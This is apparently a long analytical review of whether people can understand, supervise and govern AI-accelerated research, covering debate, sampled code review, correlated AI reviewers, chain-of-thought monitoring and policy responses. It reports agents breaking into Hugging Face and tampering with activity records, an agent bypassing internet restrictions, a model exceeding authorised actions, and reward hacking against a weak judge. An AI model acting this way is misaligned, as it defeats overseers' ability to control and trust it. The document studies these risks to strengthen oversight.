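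Nearly every result in the table is easier to verify than to explain. Other sciences lack this advantage, because no program can certify that a drug is safe or that a new material will last for 50 years. In those fields, people who don't know why something works have to rely on tests, which are slower and less conclusive than checking by program.

### Too hard or too much?

People can fail to understand a result because its ideas are too hard, because somebody explained it badly, or because hundreds of other results appeared at the same time. Vinge expected the ideas to be too hard, but the mathematical cases so far look more like the other two. Alpöge admits that his code "is full of garbage" and expects someone to find a much simpler route. Human work can also be hard to absorb. Mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro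 Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

This evidence is limited, because nobody can be sure how hard an idea is to understand until somebody has understood it. A few of the unread proofs may contain ideas that no person can grasp.

Growth in the number of results can greatly reduce the share that people understand, even if the results are no harder than before. If a field can absorb 100 new results a year, and AI doubles the field's output every year from 100, then after three years the field produces 800 results a year and people understand an eighth of them.

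Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the same thing is happening inside AI companies. They think the amount of work could overwhelm people long before it becomes too difficult for them to judge, which is what researchers worried about overseeing advanced AI have mostly pictured. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. The rate of comments was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents.

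Bodkin and colleagues also quote people at AI companies. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more, and that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. These are anecdotes, and fewer comments per line don't prove that reviewers understand less, since some AI-written code is routine. But the evidence is consistent with an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding bugs than those who didn't, and they weren't much faster on average.

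Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors regularly pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it, as in a thesis defence. The staff may not use AI during the questioning. Between them, they must know all the important aspects of the work. They need a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it, but only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis.

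If the staff failed, they would have to stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until they could explain it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. Auditors would examine only a sample, which keeps the cost down. Since the staff wouldn't know which pieces the auditors would choose, they would have a reason to understand all of their work.

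The proposal is sensible because it tests understanding directly. By contrast, work can count towards Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude "leads" if people supervise and approve it without understanding it. But the audits don't require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does any better than the industry as a whole can, which is not very well. A company could therefore pass every audit with a model whose behaviour nobody understands, so it would also need other safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

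### Learning from better players

Chess and Go players have had access to superhuman machines for years, so their experience offers some evidence about whether people can learn from such machines. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, which was self-taught and so might have found ideas that people had missed.

Schut and colleagues searched the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that might correspond to strategic ideas. They kept the ideas that another network could learn from examples and that were unusual in human games. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas and asked them to choose a move. The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's own choices for those positions, then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than they had on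 the first set.

The study had four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. It still gives some reason to think researchers can extract an idea from a superhuman system and teach it to people, at least to people who are already world-class.

The evidence from Go covers far more games. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chances of winning after that move with the chances after the program's own choice. Human play improved significantly after AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best players in 2016. Professionals also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position,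 and these new moves were better than earlier novelties.

Because a program judged the moves, a player who just copied AI moves would also seem to have improved. Some professionals do memorise the openings that programs recommend. This is a weaker form of learning, since a player can know that a move is good without knowing why. However, copying is less useful in the middle of a game, when the position is usually new to both the player and the program.

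Learning from AI is also much easier in Go than in a new science. The rules of Go never change, players can use a program to check any position within seconds, and they have had years to study. A biologist may have to wait months for each answer while AI systems move on to other questions. The games show that a system can be far better than people without being incomprehensible to them, but they provide little evidence about how much people could learn while it kept advancing.

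### What understanding costs

If AI systems can find correct answers without human help, people need a reason to spend time understanding those answers. Heidari and Mohseni assume for the sake of argument that AI is better than people at all the core tasks of science, and still argue that durable human understanding is one of science's essential aims. They give three reasons. Understanding is valuable in itself. It lets people notice and correct failures, including those of the AI systems. And a society that doesn't understand what it relies on can't properly debate where it wants to go.

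The second reason matters most for human influence. A health minister can approve a drug without knowing why it works, as long as trials show that it is safe and effective. But trials cover a limited range of patients and conditions. People who understand the drug's mechanism are much more likely to predict problems outside that range, or to find the cause without relying on the AI system that may have made the mistake.

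Heidari and Mohseni use these aims to derive a test for handing a task to AI. The scientific community must remain able to explain, defend and challenge the results, and it must keep the skills to do so. People who are accountable for their decisions must also choose the questions and judge what the results mean. AI can do a lot under these rules, including suggesting hypotheses, running routine analyses and checking for mistakes, but young researchers should first learn to do the important parts themselves.

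The obvious objection is that people will die if science slows down. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test doesn't stop anyone from using a treatment that works. Scientists would label it "verified" but not yet "understood", and anyone who relied on it in a later argument would mention that it wasn't yet understood. Funders would pay people to explain it, with priority given to cases where a hidden mistake would do the most harm. In an extreme emergency, a democratic decision could suspend the requirement to understand the research altogether. They admit that their proposal would still slow discovery somewhat, because people who are explaining old results aren't finding new ones.

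Taking time to understand an AI's results slows progress proportionally more when everything else is fast. In the earlier example of a treatment that takes ten years to develop, thinking 100 times faster and halving the time for trials, building and approval cut the total to 3.04 years. If researchers spent six more months understanding the AI's results before the trials began, the total would be 3.54 years, and the overall speedup would fall from 3.3 times to 2.8 times. That delay seems reasonable for a new medicine.

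Waiting for people to understand each result would slow mathematics much more than medicine, because mathematical research doesn't depend on results from patients. Finding and checking the Navier–Stokes proof took 105 hours, or a little over four days. If AI systems had to wait seven weeks for people to understand each result before building on it, every step would take about 53 days, and progress would be 12 times slower.

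Heidari and Mohseni avoid most of this slowdown by letting research build on results that nobody understands yet, provided that scientists label them as such. But if AI systems keep adding to those results faster than people can explain them, the labels will only record how far behind people have fallen. In fields where little else slows research down, people would eventually have to choose between slower progress and a growing body of results that work but that they can't explain.

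### Keeping up by changing people

Some writers hope to avoid this choice by making people more capable. In his 1993 essay, Vinge recommended "intelligence amplification", which ranges from better teamwork between people and computers to direct links with the brain. He thought building on human minds ought to be easier than creating equally capable ones from nothing. Kurzweil's predicted merger of people and computers would serve the same purpose.

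So far, AI systems have advanced enormously while human brains have stayed the same, and any serious change to the brain would have to go through the same slow trials as other medicine. The amplification people do have comes from working with AI. With Claude, Alpöge could prove far more than he could have alone, but he couldn't explain everything he had proved. To help with comprehension, human enhancement would have to increase what people can understand as well as what they can produce.

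Whether observers could understand an acceleration would also depend on whether they were part of it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter imagines a society of minds that run on computers. If the computers became a thousand times faster, all the members would think faster by the same amount, so life would feel normal to them, except that the outside world would seem to have almost stopped. Outsiders would see activity too fast to follow, and Hutter thinks it might eventually look like random noise to them.

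The members of Hutter's society keep up only because they speed up along with everything they need to understand. Enhanced people would have the same advantage only if they kept pace with the AI systems around them. Anyone who couldn't afford the enhancement, or didn't want it, would remain outside this group and could experience a singularity where its members saw ordinary history.

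## Can people supervise AI systems that do most of the research?

People who can't keep up with a line of research may still be able to direct it. A hospital manager with no surgical training can decide which operations the hospital offers and close a ward where too many patients die. She relies on death rates, inspections and the opinions of other surgeons. If AI systems did most of the research, people would need similar ways to judge work they hadn't done and might not fully understand.

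### Directing research from outside

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the most detailed argument that people could supervise AI systems that do most of the research. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, expects AI to improve through many separate systems rather than through a single machine that rewrites itself. Each system, which he calls a service, would have a limited task, such as proposing a design, training a model or testing it. Together, these services could automate all of AI research and eventually do any task better than people, although none of them would have the job of improving itself.

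Drexler distinguishes three roles for people in research done mostly by AI. Participation means carrying out research steps, which can slow the work down. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching things like information flow, resource use and the abilities of new components, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous. He argues that guidance and monitoring don't have to slow research down because they happen outside the research loop. If so, a company could take people out of the daily work and still leave them in charge.

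He also thinks people have little reason to hand over large decisions. Missile defence and financial trading need reactions faster than any person's, so competition pushes people to automate them. But a system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest several excellent options for a person to choose from, by gut feeling if time is short. People can also approve in advance a plan that allows very fast responses.

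The weakest premise is that AI research can stay separate from the outside world until somebody approves its products. Research agents that run code and use networks can affect the world while they work. If people review the work from outside the loop, the research continues while they do. Suppose each round of improvement takes two hours and a person needs two days to assess one. By the time she finds a fault, another 24 rounds have built on it. She can restore an older version of the software, but that won't undo the leak of a private file.

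Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A simple program that opens the gates of a dam has far more power than a superhuman chess program. They therefore think people can let AI systems become very capable and still decide how much power to give them. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns instead of doing the lifting themselves. They think companies will want this control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

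That incentive is the weak point, because it applies only to mistakes that a company notices and has to pay for. A company would easily notice a jammed machine but could miss a flawed experiment, which can look exactly like a good one. Capability also isn't always separate from power, because a system that is good enough at hacking can get access nobody gave it.

A third argument concerns the design of AI itself. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, proposes systems that grow as a hierarchy of modules, each simple enough for an expert to inspect. People could then change such a system directly, as engineers change software, instead of only nudging its behaviour through training. Erden concludes that the degree of human guidance over self-improving AI will be "more of a choice rather than an inevitability". (Erden uses "singularity" for very rapid technological change,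 so on that definition people could guide one.)

This conclusion depends on a kind of AI that exists only in early prototypes. Erden considers today's neural networks incomprehensible, and argued in 2025 that they lacked any mechanism for driving recursive improvement. The second claim looks doubtful now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research. If today's kind of AI drives the acceleration, Erden's argument gives no reason to expect people to be able to guide it.

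### When is checking easier than doing?

All three arguments depend on people being able to judge results they couldn't have produced. Sometimes they clearly can. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes many attempts by hand, but anyone can check 83 × 97 with one multiplication. Proofs in Lean are a more extreme case, because a computer can check millions of lines that no person has read.

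At other times, checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. A program can pass a thousand tests and still have a fault. To judge whether an experiment was worth running, a scientist may need to know the field as well as the experiment's designer does.

Confirming a fault that somebody has pointed out is usually easier than establishing that there are no faults. If a critic claims that a program crashes when a list is empty, a supervisor can test it with an empty list. Several methods of *scalable oversight* use this difference. In scalable oversight, people check work that they could not do or fully check alone, often with help from AI.

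*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person questioning a stronger AI system as a verifier who runs a series of checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are at most 10% and 5%, one round lets a false claim through at most 15% of the time, and three independent rounds all do so at most 0.15³, or about 0.3%, of the time. In open-ended research, though, both rates are hard to know, and a false claim that survives one round may survive the next for the same reason.

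### Letting AI systems argue

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one. In a common variant, one system proposes an answer and the other criticises it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak judge train a stronger model. The researchers gave a Google model mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a smaller, weaker model judged its answer to be correct. They used the right answers only to measure the results. The model learned to convince the judge instead of solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. As a result, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

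Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, played by the same model, which they rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they trained the model on the right answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because nobody can tell when to stop training without an answer key.

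However, the critic first learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its criticisms to 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, but they admit that a word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated fault. In research, people may most need a critic's help with complicated faults.

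To be useful, a critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. One independent criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, companies could cheaply test whether it outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks its claims.

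Debate somewhat improves people's judgments too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies. About half of the participants started with a mistaken view. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose correctly 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Hearing from a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer did not help.

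Accuracy did improve, but tossing a coin would give 50%. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by how confident each person was, raised accuracy to 65.3%. People who were at least 85% confident were right three quarters of the time, but they gave only 28% of the verdicts. A company could act on confident verdicts alone, but it would need another way to decide most questions. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while a small open model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

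If debaters become too capable for their judge, people might supervise them in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled this as a series of contests between players with ratings like those in chess. Across a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger of two chess players would score about 91%, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games. The rates fell further when the supervised systems were stronger. These games are simplified models of oversight, so the percentages are weak evidence about any particular laboratory. But a chain of supervisors can fail at any link, so if each of five independent steps worked 90% of the time, all five would work only 59% of the time.

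### Reading 200 changes out of 10,000

Most supervision inside a company is simpler than a debate. People read a sample of the work and hope it represents the rest. Suppose AI systems make 10,000 changes a week to a company's research software, and ten of them are faulty. People have time to read 200 randomly chosen changes, or 2%. Even if they recognise every fault they read, each faulty change has a 98% chance of going unread, so the chance that they see none of the ten is about 0.98¹⁰, or 82%.

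Over a year, people would almost certainly see some of the faults, about 10 out of 520. They could estimate from these that roughly one change in a thousand is faulty, but the other 510 or so faulty changes would already be in use. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to stop a particular fault, though it works well for estimating how common faults are. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault each week, people would have to read about 2,600 changes a week.

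They can do much better by reading the changes that could cause the most damage, such as those that affect security or the training of new models. Suppose the riskiest 500 changes contain eight of the ten faults. If people spend all their time on these changes, they can read 40% of them, and the chance that they see none of the faults falls below 2%.

An AI reviewer could read every change. Suppose it flags 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. It would send about 108 changes a week to people, who would have time to read them all. A second reviewer of the same quality, if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, would catch 80% of the faults the first had missed, and people would then have slightly more than 200 changes a week to read.

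| What people read each week | Faults they find, on average | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 changes at random | 0.2 | People recognise every fault they read |
| 200 of the riskiest 500 changes | 3.2 | People also know where most of the faults will be |
| Everything that one AI reviewer flags | 8 | The reviewer really does catch 80% of faults |
| Everything that either of two AI reviewers flags | 9.6 | The reviewers' mistakes are also unrelated |

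Each improvement needs an additional assumption. If the riskiest 500 changes contained only two of the ten faults, the chance of seeing none would rise from under 2% to 36%, and the other eight would always get through. People could spend some of their time on random checks to find out whether they were looking in the wrong place, but that would be slow. If two faults a week fell outside the risky group and people read 50 of the other 9,500 changes each week, they would find one about every two years.

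The example also covers only accidental faults. An AI system with the wrong aims might produce faults that are harder to find, and a reviewer's success rate on accidental faults would then be a poor guide to how many of these the reviewer would catch.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

AI reviewers' mistakes are not in fact unrelated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between the errors of ten AI judges, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they always coincided. The average for two judges was 0.21, which made the ten judges about as informative as 3.5 independent ones. This fits the standard formula for the effective number of judges:

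n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the result is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. Adding more judges could never raise the result above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

In the example above, two reviewers whose errors were independent would together miss 4% of faults. If their errors had a correlation of 0.21, they would miss about 7.4%, so roughly three faults would get through every four weeks instead of fewer than two.

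The problem seems to be worse for better models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities grow. Hossain and colleagues found especially strong correlations among the most accurate judges they tested, even judges from different companies. If a company used one model to write its software and a copy of that model to review it, the copy would be likely to overlook the same things as the original.

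But better reviewers also make fewer mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults independently would together miss 4%. If each missed only 5%, the two together would miss about 2.6%, even with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. More capable reviewers can therefore still improve supervision, but people may treat agreement among them as stronger evidence than it is.

Letting AI judges discuss a case can make this worse. Carro and colleagues found that on panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion tended to help. Variety among reviewers is valuable, but it may become harder to find if the best models all make mistakes on the same cases.

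Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes with a small set of examples whose answers people already trust. A company could do this with old software changes whose faults it has since found. This test would be useful, but it can't measure how often reviewers miss kinds of fault that nobody has noticed yet.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Supervisors can check this text, called the chain of thought, as well as the result. A person or another program can look in it for signs that the model has misunderstood its task or plans to cheat, perhaps before it has done any harm.

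*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes this as good fortune that developers can't take for granted. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks acceptable to a monitor, the text may become less informative. Developers may also build models that reason internally rather than in words. The study itself finds that reasoning can also become harder to monitor when rewards don't properly match what developers want. This is worrying because developers could lose some of their ability to supervise a model through an ordinary training mistake, without anyone deciding to hide anything.

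*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides chain-of-thought monitoring into a sequence of five conditions and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. If several indicators got worse at once, the earliest affected condition in the sequence would show where monitoring first failed. With these indicators, outsiders could see whether monitoring was becoming less reliable, even if nobody yet knew why.

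There are already signs that supervision in general is becoming harder. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, write that recent generations of AI systems are harder to oversee, and that using AI reliably for oversight remains an unsolved problem. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper quotes a similar admission from a post by Pachocki on OpenAI's website: "As the systems become more capable, the results become harder to interpret". Developers have commercial reasons to play down such problems, so these statements deserve some weight.

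### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests separately worked together, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions, as Chan and colleagues summarise. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents, so people could still intervene, but their supervision had failed to prevent the attack.

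The incident is strong evidence against two of the assumptions that make supervision look easy. Drexler expected AI research to have no direct effect on the outside world until people built applications from it, and he thought harmful collusion between AI systems would require unusual and fragile conditions. These agents were still in a company's testing process. They also had access nobody had meant to give them. This makes limiting what AI systems are allowed to do, which Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires, harder than listing permissions.

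One failure doesn't show that supervision can't work. Drexler, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the company had supervised its agents badly and could now improve. But a company has to notice failures to learn from them, and in this case the victim announced the attack first.

### Is less oversight the plan?

Piper thinks the leading companies are deliberately moving towards less supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic want AI systems to do most of the work of developing better AI. Their staff would read experimental results, review AI-written reports and try to make sure the systems were still doing what they should. As research sped up, each new report would arrive before anyone had finished reading the last. Piper argues that people don't have enough attention to monitor so many agents, and that the public would try to stop the companies if it understood what they intended.

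She is probably right about attention. If a company with thousands of staff ran the millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues consider possible, it would have about a thousand for every employee. Even if every employee spent 40 hours a week supervising, each AI researcher would get about two and a half minutes of human attention a week.

Her weakest premise is that people necessarily oversee less when they do less of the work. The companies plan to automate research, but neither presents weaker oversight as an aim. A person with two and a half minutes per researcher can still supervise reasonably well if she spends the time on the few projects that matter most and can trust whatever selects them. So the problem Piper raises about the reports is more serious than the shortage of time. The hospital manager gets death rates from somebody other than the surgeon. If AI systems do the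 research, select the results and write the summary, people likewise need an independent way to find out when the summary is wrong.

Competition makes it harder to keep even a good system of approvals. The faster the research gets, the more a company gains by leaving people out. Suppose AI systems take 28 days to prepare a new version of a model, and people then take two days to approve it. Skipping the approval would speed up development by only 7%. If the AI systems could prepare a version in two days, skipping the approval would double the pace.

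People can reduce this delay by making AI systems wait only before steps that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a model or giving it access to outside networks. If one version in ten involved such a step, the average time per version would rise from 2 days to 2.2 instead of 4. That is a modest delay for keeping people in control of the most important decisions, as long as they can identify those steps in advance. But a company that accepted it would still take 10% longer per version than an equally capable rival that didn't.

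## Can governments and companies steer progress this fast?

Few governments could approve anything important in two days. If technology advanced ten times as fast as now, voters who choose a government every four years would see forty years' worth of new technology between elections. So even if every AI company kept its systems under control, everybody else might have little say in what the companies did with them.

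### The Cuban missile crisis in 31 hours

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress could fit into a decade. To show how little time that could leave for decisions, they imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and upheavals from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, which took 13 days in 1962, begins in late 1928 and ends after 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

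In the real Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike at first, but after six days of argument he announced a naval blockade instead. At ten times the speed, those six days would be about 14 hours. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

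People need as long as ever to think, talk and sleep, unlike the minds in Hutter's imagined society, which speed up along with everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining a century in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The best argument that speed by itself could take away people's influence over a technology is that they need time to notice what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out while it can still make a difference. If all of that takes two years and the situation changes completely every six months, their choices will have no effect, even if every AI system obeys.

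The missile crisis is an imperfect example, though. It lasted 13 days largely because ships take time to cross an ocean and leaders take time to decide, and faster science wouldn't change either. A tenfold acceleration would more likely bring new crises ten times as often, each lasting about as long as before. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the compressed decade would have more than one narrow escape from nuclear war a year. Leaders would have time to think about any one crisis, but might have to deal with several at once.

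### Slow for lack of staff, or slow on purpose

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Some of their slowness comes from a shortage of labour. Officials have to read evidence, draft rules and answer thousands of public comments, and AI systems could help them do this in hours. Other delays have a purpose. Courts hear both sides and allow appeals so that they punish fewer innocent people, and many parliaments have a second chamber so that a narrow majority can't rush through a bad law. Removing these delays would weaken those protections.

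Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law takes 24 months to pass, with 15 spent on analysis and drafting and nine on consultation, debate and votes. If AI cut the 15 months to one, the law would take ten months. Lawmaking would be 2.4 times as fast, but still far too slow to keep up with a tenfold acceleration.

Governments can avoid much of the delay by making decisions in advance. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. Regulators approved this rule years ago, so nobody has to debate it during a crash. Parliaments could likewise decide now what an AI company must prove before it hands more of its research over to AI systems. Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare in this way because an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking. But choosing the trigger is difficult. A share index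 is a single public number, whereas most signs of a dangerous acceleration are inside companies, and legislators would have to guess years ahead which ones matter.

Some agreements are possible only if people make them early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a promise to share power once someone builds superhuman AI. Companies and countries might agree to this while they don't know who will lead, but a clear leader would have much less reason to. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to start designing laws for new subjects, such as the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space, and to remove rules that needlessly stop officials from using advanced AI.

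AI advice would help governments less than its speed suggests. A president with 20 minutes could get a much better summary of her options, but she would have to trust it, and the companies she most needs to regulate would probably have built the system that wrote it. She could consult systems from several companies, but those systems might all overlook the same thing.

### Viruses spread by themselves

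Uneven acceleration creates a different problem. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could help people design both faster, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to one person at a time. Cyberattacks and cyberdefences are better matched because both are digital, but a software fix still protects a hospital only once the hospital has installed it.

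Suppose a new kind of threat appears every five years and society needs a year to build a defence. Society is then exposed for one year in five. If threats start to appear every six months and each defence still takes a year, society always faces two threats it can't yet defend against.

Governments could respond by changing the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in *Existential Risks* (2002) and called it differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. In the example, a government might pay for factories that could produce a new vaccine within a month. If the factories were ready before the threats multiplied, society would be exposed for one month in six, slightly less than at the start. The government would need to predict only that some virus was likely,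 not which one.

Chan and colleagues list several ways to pay for such priorities, including tax incentives, prizes, grants of computing power and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. They suggest using these for AI safety research and treatments for neglected diseases if companies have too little reason to work on them already.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz apply the same idea to jobs in *Steering Technological Progress* (2026). They ask how governments could favour inventions that make human work more valuable over inventions that replace it, for example by taxing robots. In their model, steering helps most where the social safety net is weak. Its benefits grow at first as technology makes labour less valuable. They later shrink because protecting wages achieves little, and governments do better by redistributing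 income.

Steering is hardest when one technology does both good and harm. A model that can design vaccines may also be able to design viruses, so a government can't subsidise vaccine design and hold back virus design just by choosing which models to fund. It can still decide who can use the model and for what, as long as it acts before somebody publishes or steals the model.

### What a pause costs

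A government or company that holds a technology back also has to worry about others that don't. A company that stops for six weeks falls six weeks behind a rival that moves at the old pace. If the rival moves at double that pace, the company loses 12 weeks' worth of old progress, and at ten times the pace it loses more than a year's worth. Competition therefore punishes caution most when people have most reason to be cautious. (A safety team with AI help could also get more done in those six weeks, which would make the pause more useful as well as more expensive.)

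Countries have even more to lose. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might threaten it or attack first. A small group with secret access to the best systems might gain a similar advantage over its own country's courts and legislature. In that case, only a very small number of people would still influence events. These outcomes may not happen, because new abilities often spread quickly to competitors and, in some fields, help defenders more than attackers.

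A rule that bound every competitor would remove most of the disadvantage of waiting, since a company loses little if its rivals have to wait too. A law can do this within one country, but doing it between countries takes an agreement and a way to detect cheating.

American opponents of slowing down usually point to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they overestimate the danger, because Chinese companies owe much of their speed to learning from American models' outputs, copying methods that have already worked and reading published American research. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly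 change.

This reasoning works best for delays in releasing models, which don't slow research inside the companies. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would slow a self-improving loop, but ChinaTalk concedes that they would also shrink the United States' lead, probably without eliminating it.

### Three priorities for governments

Chan and colleagues want governments to start by finding out what is happening. Existing laws either don't properly cover the use of AI inside the companies that build it or don't specify what to report. Companies would have to tell governments and outside auditors how much of their research AI systems do, how fast their models are improving, how people supervise the work, and what has gone wrong. Inspectors might also work inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants.

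Their next priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. Governments could set conditions for expanding automated research, such as reliable monitoring or a limit on how fast AI capabilities may rise. They could work with data centres on procedures for pausing particular research jobs, and prepare tools to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement. To reduce the risk of war, countries would share information about incidents and rehearse their responses to crises.

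Governments should also prepare to adapt if an explosion happens anyway. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans, better medical defences and AI tools for officials. They also want safeguards against governments that misuse AI, and suggest giving citizens timely access to systems that can expose such abuses.

These proposals conflict to some extent, because a government with the power to pause research can abuse that power. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows down every company except its favourite. They leave it to policymakers to weigh this danger against the danger of an unchecked explosion.

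### What happened when companies slowed down

The second half of 2026 gave some evidence about whether anyone can hold back AI development in practice. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The company's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), says it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

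In September an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what people had authorised it to do.

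By then, some people inside the industry supported slowing down. Employees of leading AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and the head of Anthropic adopted the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted to go slower because AI was playing a growing role in building AI, and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

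Amodei thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety work. He wanted outside evaluators embedded in every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments where possible. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that he asked for limited exemptions from antitrust law so that competitors could legally coordinate on safety.

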